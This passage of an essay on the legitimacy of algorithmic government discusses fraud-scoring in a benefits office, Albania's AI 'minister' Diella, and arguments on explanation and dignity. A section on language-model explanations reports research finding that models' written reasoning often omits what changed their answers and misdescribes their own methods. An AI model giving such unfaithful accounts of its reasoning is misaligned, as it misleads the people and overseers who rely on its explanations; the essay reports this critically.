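So far, the argument supports letting the council change or withdraw a system, but not letting it order the office to pay a particular household. Elected bodies make rules for everyone partly so that a family's income doesn't depend on knowing a council member. The US Constitution forbids legislatures to pass bills of attainder, which declare particular people guilty and punish them without a trial. Ordering a payment is much milder, but a council that reviewed individual claims would still be taking over a job that should belong to someone who applies the same rules to everybody.

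If the council chose the model, the goal and the cut-off in public, democratic authority counts against an official who restarts a payment because he dislikes the result. He is replacing the public's decision with his own.

But the council also passed the rule that entitles honest households to an allowance, and the model exists to help carry out that rule. If the claimant is honest, the council decided that she should be paid. An official who has documents showing her honesty can argue that he is enforcing the council's rule against a faulty result. The strength of his argument depends on his evidence and on whether the council gave him any power to restart payments.

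The council can solve much of the problem by writing a general rule for exceptions. If a dated report from the fire brigade is enough to restart this claimant's payment, it should be enough for every claimant who has one, even if a less sympathetic official handles the case. Officials could then override the model in individual cases with democratic approval, and claimants would be treated equally. If the council withdraws the model altogether, it also has to decide what happens to the people whose payments the model has already stopped. Reopening only the cases that reached the newspapers would be unfair to the rest.

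Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* that officials should do more than carry out what elected leaders want. He thinks liberal democracy depends on friction from staff who argue, raise objections and delay. He reserves the word "algocracy" for systems in which algorithms support human institutions, and uses "algoarchy" for a state in which automation has removed this friction. A human in the loop doesn't prevent algoarchy if the job consists of clicking "approve" alone in a cubicle.

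Livermore is probably right that a government whose every order takes effect instantly is dangerous. His argument is much stronger for officials who object openly or refuse an unlawful order than for those who quietly make exceptions. He wants to keep a caseworker's freedom to respond to a claimant's circumstances, but the same freedom lets another caseworker turn claimants away out of dislike. Livermore distinguishes giving a contract to a relative from giving contracts that help bring a new community into politics, but he doesn't offer a test for telling them apart.

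### Can a public bind itself to an algorithm?

A majority of a city's voters could adopt the fraud model by referendum and forbid the council to withdraw it for twenty years. Supporters might say that overriding the model would then be undemocratic, since the public chose it. Governments do something similar when they make central banks independent so that ministers can't cut interest rates before an election.

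The vote gives officials a strong reason to follow the model while the rule is in force. It is less clear why the vote should bind residents who later change their minds, or who were children when it was held. Waldron discusses this problem in connection with constitutional rights. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew the Sirens would overpower his judgement. But citizens who come to disagree with an earlier majority haven't necessarily lost their judgement, and stopping them from acting on their new view looks more like one group controlling another than like self-control.

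Waldron's reply allows weaker commitments. A council might be tempted to switch off the model just before an election to please its supporters. This is close to the Ulysses case, because members can foresee the temptation and agree now that they ought to resist it. They could require six months' notice, a published reason and two separate votes, which would slow an override without preventing it. A twenty-year ban on overrides would be much harder to justify, particularly for a model whose accuracy could decline as rents, jobs and types of fraud change.

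### Does an algorithm rule over anyone?

Another objection is that Kolodny's concern about inferiority, if accepted, favours algorithms. An official who refuses your claim stands above you in some sense, but a formula that refuses it doesn't, because software has no social rank. Replacing officials with a model might then reduce the number of people who have power over others.

The usual reply is that people choose the data, the target and the cut-off, and someone can change them. This is true of every system in use, but it matters more in some than in others. If the contractor controls these choices in secret, tenants are under the contractor's power and the software only hides this. Suppose instead that the council voted for a short public formula that any resident could check and only another vote could change. It would then be hard to name anyone the formula places above anyone else,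 except the council, which residents can vote out.

In that case, I think the objection succeeds against Kolodny's argument, which would give no reason to withdraw the formula. Christiano's and Waldron's arguments would still apply, because they care about residents having an equal say over their common rules as well as about not having a master. A lottery has no rank either, yet residents could reasonably want a vote on whether the city should use one to allocate homes. But this supports only a right to reconsider the formula, which residents already have.

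### When the majority wants to discriminate

The most worrying objection is that a majority could override an accurate system because the system treats an unpopular minority fairly. Suppose staff used to refuse honest claims from recent immigrants, the model approves them, and residents elect a council that promises to bring back the old method. The council has the votes, and it would be withdrawing a system to which it had delegated power.

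Christiano's theory has an answer, because the principle that gives the council authority also limits it. An equal say matters because it is a way of publicly treating people as equals, so a council can't use its authority to publicly treat some of them as inferiors. Waldron distinguishes the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights the vote is about. Losing a vote is not in itself a sign of tyranny, but it is much more concerning when the losers are also the people whose rights are at stake, as they would be here.

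Rubel and colleagues describe the philosopher Philip Pettit's test for legitimate power, which is whether people can regard decisions that go against them as just tough luck. Suppose a tired member of staff now refuses an honest claimant whom the model would have paid. If she had an equal say in the election and the new procedure applies to everyone, she may be able to see the change as bad luck, and she can still appeal. An immigrant whom the council set out to exclude can't reasonably see it that way.

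Councils seldom announce a wish to discriminate. They are more likely to give reasons that a well-meaning council would also give, such as local knowledge or the value of personal contact. Courts can require published reasons, and the office can test its old method on past claims to see which groups it would refuse more often. If immigrants would be refused much more often, the council should have to explain why it couldn't meet its stated aim in a less harmful way. The model should face the same test, since it may have learned the old staff's prejudice from their files.

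### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's government promised to move public decisions from officials to an AI system. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, until then a digital assistant on the government's online services portal, as a minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Rama gave some of his speaking time in parliament to a video of Diella's avatar. The script included a request that lawmakers judge Diella by its function and not its origin, which is roughly the pure instrumentalist position.

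The legal basis for the virtual minister is thin. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) describes two presidential decrees, dated 12 and 15 September 2025, that made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running it. The opposition Democratic Party argued that the president had exceeded his powers. NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025) reports the party's view that only a vote of parliament could create a body of ministerial rank. Voters also had no chance to consider the plan at the May election, because Rama announced the appointment in September.

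The Albanian civil-society organisations KShH and SCiDEV (2025) found that the country's existing instruments on AI offered technical guidance but no clear legal duties, and no mechanisms for oversight or for assessing effects on human rights.

On 8 October 2026, the Constitutional Court dismissed a challenge from 39 opposition members of parliament without ruling on its merits. The court held that the disputed clauses addressed one person, the prime minister, and so weren't general rules that it could review in the abstract. It also held that a fifth of the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute about the division of powers in this case. Two judges dissented, saying they would have ruled on the merits and arguing that a minister has to be a natural person who can bear political and legal responsibility.

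The court's published reasons nevertheless come close to the chain of authorisation. The majority described Diella as a platform without legal personality, and said that using a technological tool can't create, extend, transfer or replace a power that the constitution or the law gives to an official. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that the court called for a clear legal framework, human oversight and a way to suspend a system if someone might have manipulated its data. It is uncertain how much weight these statements will carry, because the court declined to decide the merits. One judge who agreed with the dismissal wrote separately that the majority should have stopped after finding that the clauses weren't general rules.

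If later courts follow this reasoning, an official with the legal power to award a contract keeps that power and can reject Diella's choice. Parliament could also forbid the arrangement by law, and Prime Minister Rama could presumably shut the system down, since the decrees put him in charge of running it. Channels TV quoted the opposition leader Sali Berisha asking, "Who will control Diella?" By Kolodny's standard, the prime minister's control is a reason for concern, because taking discretion away from many tender officials could leave one politician with more of it.

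Livermore, in The Regulatory Review, thinks automating procurement may be defensible in a country with a known corruption problem. He also warns that a governing coalition could lock in criteria that prevent its rivals from building support. How serious this risk is depends on the state of Albanian democracy. A commentator for European Western Balkans (2025) writes that Albania has come to resemble a single-party state, with nearly all its institutions captured. That is one critic's judgement, but Waldron's case for majority decisions assumes that democratic institutions work reasonably well. A parliamentary right to withdraw Diella would achieve little if parliament never opposed the prime minister.

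Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up in the dock*, citing the Austrian newspaper Der Standard, reports that prosecutors had the head and deputy head of the agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest while investigating whether the agency steered tenders towards friendly companies. Whether or not the allegations are true, someone who can alter the selection criteria unnoticed might influence every tender, while a corrupt official can fix one at a time.

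It is also unclear how much Diella has decided. In October 2025, DW found no evidence that it had a real decision-making role, and the government had published no details of its training data or human supervision. An undated announcement by the Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, presents the use of AI in procurement as a goal for autumn of the following year. In November 2026, Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. We can therefore learn much more from the case about who would be responsible for an algorithm's decisions than about whether Albanians would have to give up accuracy to overrule it.

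According to *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama now says anyone with concerns will be able to check the procurement process by hand. This would help a losing bidder find a mistake, but she would still need an official or court with the power to reverse the award.

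## Whether citizens must be able to understand and accept the procedure

Being allowed to check an automated decision does little for people who can't understand it. If the benefits office gave a claimant the fraud model's entire code, she would probably know no more about why her payment stopped. Some philosophers think her inability to understand the decision makes it illegitimate, however accurate the model is. If they are right, the council has a reason to withdraw the model, and its earlier vote to adopt the model doesn't remove that reason.

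### Danaher's argument

Danaher separates two complaints about government by algorithm. The first, mainly about privacy, is that authorities collect and use people's data without their knowledge or consent. The second, opacity, is that nobody can follow the reasoning behind a decision. A claimant could willingly supply every document in her file and still not know why they produced a score of 0.83.

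His argument about opacity is short:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. So reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of those procedures.

The first premise draws on theories like Estlund's, which require a procedure to be justifiable to people in terms they can grasp. Danaher thinks people must be able to examine and criticise the factors a tax tool uses, not just know that it picks out likely evaders, because treating them as moral equals requires this. He doesn't think they need every technical detail, but he never says how much detail is enough, which makes the premise hard to apply.

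He gives three reasons for the second premise. Companies and governments keep many systems secret. Machine learning produces rules that nobody wrote and that even the programmers may be unable to explain. Each new program is usually built on older ones, so the result depends on how they all interact. A law could force a contractor to disclose its code, but the other two obstacles would remain.

Danaher's main illustration is Amazon's "chaotic storage" system. People used to store similar items together in warehouses, so a worker who knew the scheme could find a DVD unaided. Amazon's software gives each item a barcode and assigns it to whatever shelf has room. This wastes less space and time, but workers now have to follow a route that the software plots. They know what the system is for, but no human could keep track of all the barcodes and empty shelves. Danaher fears that public decision-making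 could change in the same way, starting with simple tools and ending with ones that nobody can understand.

The example illustrates lost participation better than lost comprehension. The rule "Put it where there's room" is very simple, and the workers lack only the memory to apply it. The fraud model has the opposite problem, because the official can find what he needs in the claimant's file without software but can't tell why the model scores three addresses and some irregular deposits at 0.83 rather than 0.6.

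### Why he would keep the systems anyway

The writer Evgeny Morozov has urged people to sabotage algorithmic systems in defence of democracy. Danaher disagrees, partly because the technology is already everywhere and hard to notice, but mostly because it does a lot of good. Understaffed tax agencies can use it to find evasion that would otherwise deprive public services of money. Automated decisions might also be fairer. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation protects minorities by giving officials less discretion to act on their biases, and even suggests that some of the unease about algorithms comes from a majority that benefits from those biases. Danaher doesn't go that far, since programmers can build their own biases into software. But he concludes that opacity is one drawback to weigh against gains in accuracy and fairness.

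This makes his conclusion much milder than his premises suggest. If comprehension were necessary for legitimacy, no gain in tax revenue could make up for losing it. Danaher seems to treat comprehension as one valuable feature of a procedure among several. If so, the council can't justify withdrawing the model just by showing that it is opaque.

He then looks for ways to keep the benefits and restore understanding. Human review is the obvious option, but he has two doubts about it. If nobody can interpret the model, the reviewer can review only the result. If experts can interpret it, claimants and courts will depend on them, which replaces rule by algorithm with rule by experts.

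Danaher's other proposals are meant to help ordinary people directly. Drugs or implants might improve their thinking, but modest improvements wouldn't let anyone follow a calculation over billions of data points. Citizens could record the authorities, but this would give them more data without helping them understand how the authorities use it. They could have their own AI assistants to explain the other systems, but somebody else would have to build the assistants. Danaher also points to human-computer chess teams, which at the time outplayed both people and computers alone. The best teams didn't have the strongest human players, who were too inclined to second-guess the computer, so a good partnership might involve more deference to the machine. People might even merge with machines, but he finds this speculative and doubts that they would remain the individual citizens whose participation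 matters. He thinks review combined with some form of enhancement is the most viable answer, but he isn't optimistic that the enhancement will come in time.

Danaher gives up on human review too quickly. Claimants who rely on an expert to explain a decision are not ruled by her, because she has no power to make it. But it matters a great deal who she works for. A tenants' adviser with access to the model could test how the score changes when she corrects an address, and claimants who distrusted her could go to someone else. They would be much worse off if the only person able to explain the model worked for the contractor that sold it.

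### Lazar on what the public must be able to check

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2024) argues for a publicity requirement that applies when someone uses power to govern others and the stakes are high. Reasonably competent members of the community must then be able to determine whether those in power are acting legitimately, by which he means within proper limits and procedures, and whether they have the right to hold that power at all. Explanations don't have to be tailored to each citizen's abilities, but they must be good enough for a competent person who makes some effort.

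His simplest argument is that people can't hold officials to rules if they can't tell whether officials are following them. He adds that equality depends partly on how people understand their relations with each other, so you aren't being treated as an equal if you can't tell whether you are. He also compares authorising a government to giving consent, which is worth little if you don't know what you are consenting to.

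To show that authority itself depends on publicity, Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random. The town notifies only the people picked and keeps no record. When one of them orders you to pick up a wrapper, you can't tell whether he is a constable. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him any authority. But he may have authority even though you are blameless for ignoring him, as you would be with a real police officer who had lost her badge. The difference matters for past decisions. If secrecy destroys authority, every payment the office stopped under unpublished rules was invalidly stopped from the start, but if secrecy only excuses people who disobey, those decisions might stand.

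Lazar doesn't think the public needs to follow the model's arithmetic. The benefits office would have to explain which rule the software applies, whether anyone changed the rule to make it easier to program, and what data the model learned from. It should also test whether changing a detail that ought to be irrelevant, such as the claimant's race, changes the score, though Lazar warns that this test misses discrimination through other facts that stand in for race. The office would need a record of who chose the target and the cut-off, and who gave them the power to do so, all the way back to the voters.

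He also wants to know how easily a decision could have gone the other way. Suppose the contractor trained two models, each right on 900 of 1,000 claims. If they make entirely different mistakes, they disagree about 200 claims. For those 200 households, the rent depends on which model the contractor happened to deliver, and both models would score the same in an audit of overall accuracy.

An office could provide nearly all of this even if nobody understood the model's inner workings. Lazar's requirement is therefore easier to meet than Danaher's, and refusing to meet it is harder to excuse. The contractor can't use the difficulty of the mathematics as a reason to withhold what the model was trained to predict.

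Many people would still choose a treatment that works over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine has three features government often lacks: researchers can test treatments in controlled trials, patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient both want the patient to recover. The benefits office could have the first if it thoroughly investigated a random sample of claims, including ones the model passed. It would lack the third if the contractor earned a fee for every payment it stopped, so the case for accepting an opaque model depends partly on the terms of the contract.

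Lazar also has a reason for wanting explanations even if the model were perfectly accurate. Someone who makes every decision by horoscope and gets lucky is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they were right. He thinks the same is true of a community that relies on a model it can't understand. Residents have reason to regret this, but it is a weak reason for the council to withdraw the model if doing so would leave more honest families without rent money.

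Publishing everything might help cheats avoid detection. Lazar answers that officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, so they can sometimes give them to its representatives in private. This is sensible for the exact factors in a fraud score, but an ordinary resident can then no longer check for herself and has to trust a committee, which brings back a little of Danaher's worry about experts. The council could reduce this problem by keeping only those factors secret and publishing the goal, the cut-off and the test results.

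### Explanations that give officials more power

An explanation can also leave people more dependent. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency* (2025), examines counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have needed to be different for them to get another result. The benefits office might tell the claimant that she would have kept her allowance if she had stayed at one address all year. This explanation is easy to understand, and software can produce it without revealing how the model works. But it is useless to a family that had to move because their flat burned down.

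Even useful advice of this kind can give the state more power over how people live. Pamuk imagines a child-protection system telling parents that they could keep their child if they moved home or started mental health treatment. The advice would give them more power to get what they want, though they would have little choice but to obey it, without knowing whether it made sense. Human caseworkers make similar demands, but parents can argue with them.

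Releasing technical information instead creates a different dependence. Engineers often explain a complex model by building a simpler one that approximates it, and someone has to judge which features the simpler model should preserve. Lay people then need experts to interpret the result. Government officials may need them too, and often hire them from the firms that build the systems.

Pamuk proposes instead that officials justify the system as a whole. They would explain why it pursues its goal, how well its designers trained it for that goal, and who gains and loses from its use. She applies this to "Catch and Revoke", a policy the US State Department announced in March 2025, under which an AI tool searches foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. Press reports counted 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half, and the students saw no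 evidence against them. The department could publish the phrases that the tool treats as suspicious without explaining why someone should lose a visa over a social media post, or how many innocent students the government is prepared to expel.

This kind of justification would have been very useful to the benefits office's council when it was choosing the cut-off, but it is much less useful to the claimant. She might accept the goal, the cut-off and the published error rates and still want to know whether the decision about her was one of the errors. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* explains why the office should want her to know this too. People who contest decisions act as fire alarms for a failing system, and if they can't understand a decision well enough to challenge it, officials lose one of their main ways of finding out that the model has gone wrong.

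### Are human officials any easier to understand?

Few voters could have explained how the benefits office decided claims before it bought the model. Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, points out that voters are usually rational not to find out, because learning takes effort and one vote rarely changes anything. He accepts that this is a problem, and compares it to a city that holds a public consultation open to everyone in a place that can be reached only by helicopter, so the poor can't get there. An algorithm that people could understand only after expensive training is just as inaccessible, and the people it judges are often those least able to afford the training. He therefore weakens Danaher's first premise to the claim that a lack of comprehension gives us some reason to think a decision less legitimate, which other considerations can outweigh.

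He argues that accuracy can do so, using stories about Queen Oona, who judges criminal cases. Hunger and polo results affect her verdicts. A sage who never explains herself starts advising Oona, and auditors confirm that the verdicts become more accurate. Most of us would welcome the sage. With experience, Oona then develops a feel for cases that she can't put into words, and she becomes even more accurate. Chomanski thinks we should welcome this too. If so, we should be equally happy if she reached the same accuracy by deferring to the sage whenever they disagreed, since in both versions she can't give reasons for some of her verdicts.

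The two versions differ in who decides. Oona holds an office and the sage doesn't, which matters if authority must come from something other than skill. It is also doubtful that defendants should welcome Oona's unexplained instincts. An appeal court would probably object to a conviction based on a judge's feeling, even if that judge's feelings had an excellent record.

Chomanski's evidence about real judges is harder to dismiss. A 2010 review by Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Sporer found that the reasons judges give for their sentences do not reliably indicate what influenced those sentences. In one study they reviewed, judges deciding on bail described a complex set of considerations, including the defendant's ties to the community, but their decisions followed the prosecutor's recommendation. If that is typical, we would lose less understanding than it appears by replacing judges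 with an opaque model.

Lazar replies that public explanations don't have to reveal anyone's private thoughts. A court can show which procedure it followed, what evidence it admitted, and whether the judge had the power to rule. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg goes further, arguing that institutions demand reasons from people because people are inscrutable and prone to error. A stated reason can be useful even if it didn't cause the decision, because an appeal court can ask whether it supports the result. But this protects people only against bad reasons, so a judge who always sides with the prosecutor will pass review by writing a competent justification afterwards.

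Researchers discovered what the bail judges were doing by comparing many decisions, and a model is easier to study this way than a person. An office can run the claimant's file again with one address removed, then do the same with 10,000 other files. Nobody can make an official forget a claimant and assess her again. So "we can't see inside people either" is a good reply to anyone who rejects models because they are opaque, but it doesn't justify an office's refusal to let outsiders run such tests.

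Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, makes the more basic objection that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations owed to the public. When a minister hides her reasons, for example, voters can't hold her to account as they are entitled to. Volkov argues that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to these obligations in the relevant sense, so critics need another reason to call rule by algorithm illegitimate.

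Volkov is probably right that software can't owe anyone an explanation. But this matters little for the benefits office, because the city remains in charge and does have obligations. Officials breach their own duty if they install a system that leaves them unable to explain why payments were stopped. His argument would matter much more if no person or public body were responsible for the system, but then the lack of anyone who owed the public an answer would itself be a serious complaint.

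### Explanations written by language models

Danaher's personal AI assistant no longer seems far off. A language model can turn a fraud score into a clear letter in the claimant's first language and answer her questions about it. But a clear letter can still be false, and she would have no way to tell.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether the reasoning a model writes out mentions what changed its answer. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), also from Anthropic, traced how a smaller model added two-digit numbers. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit.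 When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

Newer models have replaced all of these, and the percentages could be quite different now. The results still show that a model's account of its own processing isn't enough to establish what the processing was. The same is true of the bail judges' accounts of their decisions, but an office might send out a million letters written by a model.

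How much this matters depends on what the letter is about. If the council's published rule stops payment at 0.8 and the claimant's logged score was 0.83, a language model can report both facts and anyone can check the letter against the record. Most of what Lazar asks for can be checked in this way. If the language model itself decided the claim and then wrote the reasons, the office would need separate evidence that those reasons influenced the decision. Lazar calls it a positive step that Anthropic published the principles meant to guide its Claude models, but notes that how Claude applies them remains opaque.

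### What people could accept and what they do accept

The benefits office might meet Lazar and Pamuk's requirements and find that residents still hate the model, or explain nothing and find that they like it. Surveys can show whether people accept a procedure, but whether they could reasonably accept it depends on the reasons for and against it.

Reuben Binns takes the first approach in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), asking decision-makers to justify their systems by values that no reasonable person could reject. He argues that this is necessary even where a democratic legislature has already debated the relevant laws, because legislators can't foresee how a system will develop and because having to justify a particular system makes its operators spell out their goals.

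Pamuk objects that tests like Binns's are about idealised citizens and leave real ones only to receive the justification. She prefers officials to defend their systems in openly political terms and face questions and sanctions from the public. Her approach is more democratic, but it gives less protection to unpopular groups. A council that wanted to exclude recent immigrants could defend its policy, answer every question and win the next election. Binns's test would rule the policy out even if most voters supported it.

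Actual acceptance is easier to measure. *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, reports an online experiment with 572 people. Each participant considered one of three ways of deciding the EU's budget: by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by both together. Participants rated decisions by politicians alone as the most open to citizens' participation. The researchers found no difference between politicians alone and politicians working with AI in the perceived quality of the process or the results. Participants tended to regard decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

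That result fits the view that people will accept a lot of automation if elected politicians stay involved. But respondents were judging a hypothetical arrangement, and the experiment can't show whether the politicians would do more than approve the software's proposals.

In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022), Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman asked people to rate the legitimacy of companies' algorithmic decisions in short scenarios that varied the importance of the decision, the data behind it, the outcome and the safeguards. Notices and impact assessments didn't generally make decisions seem more legitimate, but good outcomes did. The chance to appeal made bad outcomes easier to accept. Most of these benefits disappeared when the company had relied on arbitrary or morally dubious factors, such as the day of the week or a person's race.

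The last result suggests that people care about something close to what Lazar calls deciding for the right reasons. The effect of good outcomes is more ambiguous. Respondents may believe, as instrumentalists do, that good outcomes confer legitimacy, or they may be more forgiving of a procedure when they like the outcome.

Preferences about outcomes also mattered in *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference on the legitimacy of algorithmic decision-making vs. human decision-making for allocating COVID-19 vaccinations*, which tested the hypothesis that trust in the decision-maker would help people accept an allocation that favoured what they saw as the wrong groups. It didn't, whether a human or an algorithm decided. The study found no general preference for either and concluded that it doesn't matter who decides in such a high-stakes situation. That conclusion is too strong,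 since failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. It also fits poorly with the EU experiment, where the decision-maker mattered a lot. One possible explanation for the difference is that people have firm views about who should get a scarce vaccine first but much vaguer ones about the EU budget, so in the EU experiment they had little besides the decision-maker to judge.

Acceptance has practical value even when it is mistaken. *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* notes that a court without public support may struggle to enforce unpopular rulings. It also reports that people often see elected judges as more politically influenced than appointed ones. So an election, which is the council's best claim to authority, can make a judge look less legitimate. The public may be right about this, for the same reason the council shouldn't decide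 individual claims.

For the benefits office, low acceptance would be a sign of a problem that an accuracy audit could miss. If honest families think the model will accuse them of fraud, some will stop applying, and auditors will never see the claims those families didn't make. High acceptance would be harder to interpret. Most residents will never claim a housing allowance, so they risk little by approving of the model and have little reason to learn how it works. To learn whether the public accepts the model, a council would have to explain it first and then count claimants' answers separately from everyone else's.

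## Human dignity and the claim to be decided on by a person

Suppose a benefits office explains its fraud model so well that even claimants approve of it. A woman whose payment was stopped could still object that software cut off her rent money without any person thinking about her. This objection is separate from complaints about secrecy or error, and people who make it usually appeal to dignity, the worth that every human being has equally and doesn't have to earn.

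Philosophers and lawyers draw several arguments from the idea of human dignity, and some are much better than others. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq says he thinks the word "dignity" is useful only when backed by a fuller theory. He cites a 2011 survey that found US Supreme Court justices using it in five senses, including the status of an institution and the liberty of an individual.

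### Objects and averages

Immanuel Kant held that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never only as a means. The word "only" implies that we may sometimes use people as means. A passenger uses a bus driver to get to work but doesn't wrong him, because the driver has agreed to drive for reasons of his own.

German constitutional law has a similar principle, the object formula, under which the state violates people's dignity by treating them as mere objects. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a provision that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane in some circumstances. Huq quotes the court's language about people "treated as objects and at the same time deprived of their rights".

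This applies to the benefits office only if stopping someone's payment because of a score treats her as an object, which is doubtful. The plane's passengers could do nothing about a decision to kill them, while a claimant who can dispute her score still has rights that the office must respect. The comparison is fairer if the software stops her money and nobody at the office will take her call.

Reducing someone to a number isn't always degrading either. A speed camera's number measures how fast that driver was going, whereas the fraud score measures how often past claimants with similar files cheated. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), objects to the second kind of judgement because she thinks she deserves a decision about her own case, not a report on people who resemble her in a few respects.

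Susienka goes too far when she adds that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. A patient learns something useful when her doctor says that nine in ten people with her symptoms recover. Huq also points out that good human judgement relies on generalisations. The official who believes the claimant's story about the fire draws on his experience of how honest people talk. A model can also use facts about a particular person if somebody supplies them.

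Huq finds a narrower version of the complaint more persuasive. He explains it with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which your laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. While you are out, you believe that the screen is blue, and so does a friend who walks past and sees it. If it turns out not to have been blue, you were just unlucky, but your friend should have her eyes checked, because her belief, unlike yours, depended on what the screen was showing.

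For predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, Huq sees no obvious objection to evidence like yours. He thinks it is less suitable for deciding what someone has already done and holding her responsible, because it can't deter anyone. Let $A$ be the value of the allowance, $s_F$ the chance of losing it for a claimant who cheats, and $s_H$ the chance for an honest claimant with the same profile. The expected penalty for cheating is:

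$$(s_F - s_H)A$$

If the model uses only changes of address and irregular deposits, which are the same whether or not she cheats, then $s_F = s_H$, the penalty is zero, and a family with that profile gains nothing by being honest.

This objection applies to the benefits office, but not to a tool that predicts reoffending, because a claimant either has or hasn't committed fraud on a current claim. Huq replies that deterrence is the state's concern, not the claimant's. But accusing her of fraud also blames her, and she has an obvious interest in not being blamed on evidence that would look the same if she were innocent. That interest gives her a claim to better evidence rather than to a human decision-maker. A check against her former landlord's records would provide that evidence, whether an official or a computer carried it out.

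### Someone who bears the weight

Susienka has a different argument that does require a person. It starts from what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which we owe to people simply because they are people, whatever we think of their conduct or abilities. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who makes a high-stakes decision about a person owes her recognition respect, especially if their role gives them duties towards her, as a doctor's or a judge's does.
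2. Showing this respect requires someone to bear the moral weight of the decision, which means grasping what it will do to her life, endorsing it as their own and telling her.
3. AI systems can't do this, because they lack self-consciousness and don't share human vulnerability.
4. So leaving such a decision to an AI system denies her the respect she is owed.

The third premise raises the question of whether a mind must be something other than a machine to do these things. Susienka adds that even if an AI system could bear the weight, we would still have to ask whether people may delegate duties that arise from their relationships with each other.

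Her argument doesn't depend on accuracy, so she thinks the wrong remains even when the machine is correct. Two defendants could each rightly receive a life sentence. One judge has thought about what it means to lock this man up until he dies and has concluded that she must, while the other reads out what the software produced. In the second courtroom nobody has decided that the man should spend his life in prison, and a more accurate program wouldn't change that.

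Many writers worry about a "responsibility gap", in which a machine makes a mistake and nobody is to blame. Susienka's worry applies even when there is no mistake and a judge is present. Sending every defendant to the same unbiased machine wouldn't resolve it, because in her view treating them all alike in this way wouldn't recognise any of them as a person of equal moral worth in a vulnerable position.

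An obvious objection is that human decision-makers often don't bear the weight of their decisions either. An official who clears forty files before lunch may give each family little thought. Susienka can reply that this official fails the families too but, unlike an algorithm, could do better. That reply is consistent, but it means that a human signature isn't enough. The claimant needs an official with the time and inclination to think about her, and a law that merely requires a human decision can't guarantee either.

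Her argument also fits some jobs better than others. A doctor has a continuing duty to a particular patient, but the benefits official had no relationship with this claimant until he opened her file, and the office has tens of thousands of others. Susienka suggests that decisions about liberty, health and relationships most need protection. A housing allowance isn't on that list, although losing a home can damage all three.

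### What happens to those who hand over the decision

Susienka thinks that people who leave these decisions to machines degrade themselves as well as the person concerned. Judges who apply a law to one defendant after another have to keep asking whether it is just. She cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who argues that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. An official who has to tell a mother that she won't get the rent money because she has moved three times may well argue to the council for a different rule, whereas software could apply the same rule for ten years without anyone having to face her.

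Susienka draws on the philosopher John Dewey to extend this to citizens. Dewey thought democracies decay when people lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. If an AI system used people's data to work out what they wanted and acted for them, they might stop thinking of public decisions as theirs. In *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*, Brownsword holds that people express their dignity when they freely choose to do the right thing. He worries that a culture of relying on smart machines could weaken the conditions in which they learn to do so.

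These are largely predictions about psychology, and they could be wrong. An official who no longer processes 900 routine claims might spend the time on the 100 difficult ones and exercise more judgement than before. That depends on whether the office lets the official use the time this way or cuts the job.

Allowing officials to override the system may not solve the problem. Susienka doubts that they would often do it, given the pressure to conform, and she borrows Karen Yeung's term "moral crumple zones" for people who take the blame for systems they only partly control. But she accepts that AI decisions may sometimes be the best option and doesn't want to ban them altogether. She wouldn't stop someone from choosing an AI judge after a lifetime of biased treatment by human judges.

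This concession applies only to the half of her case that concerns respect owed to the claimant, which the claimant can waive. No claimant can waive the public's interest in having officials and citizens who still take responsibility for what their institutions do.

### Judges who could be defendants

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, look for a reason to keep human judges that will still hold as machines improve. They expect the usual reason, that people catch disastrous errors which machines miss, to weaken, so they argue instead that equality in a democracy requires judgement to be role-reversible, meaning that those who judge others can be judged themselves. They say that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants, because a juror can look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace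 of God go I", whereas an AI judge will never stand trial.

Their main example is the criminal jury, which suits the argument well because residents who serve today could be on trial next year. The argument suits the benefits office less well, because an official with a secure salary is unlikely ever to need a housing allowance. If role reversal is what matters, a panel of residents chosen by lot, some of whom had claimed the allowance, would be better entitled than the official to review the model's decisions.

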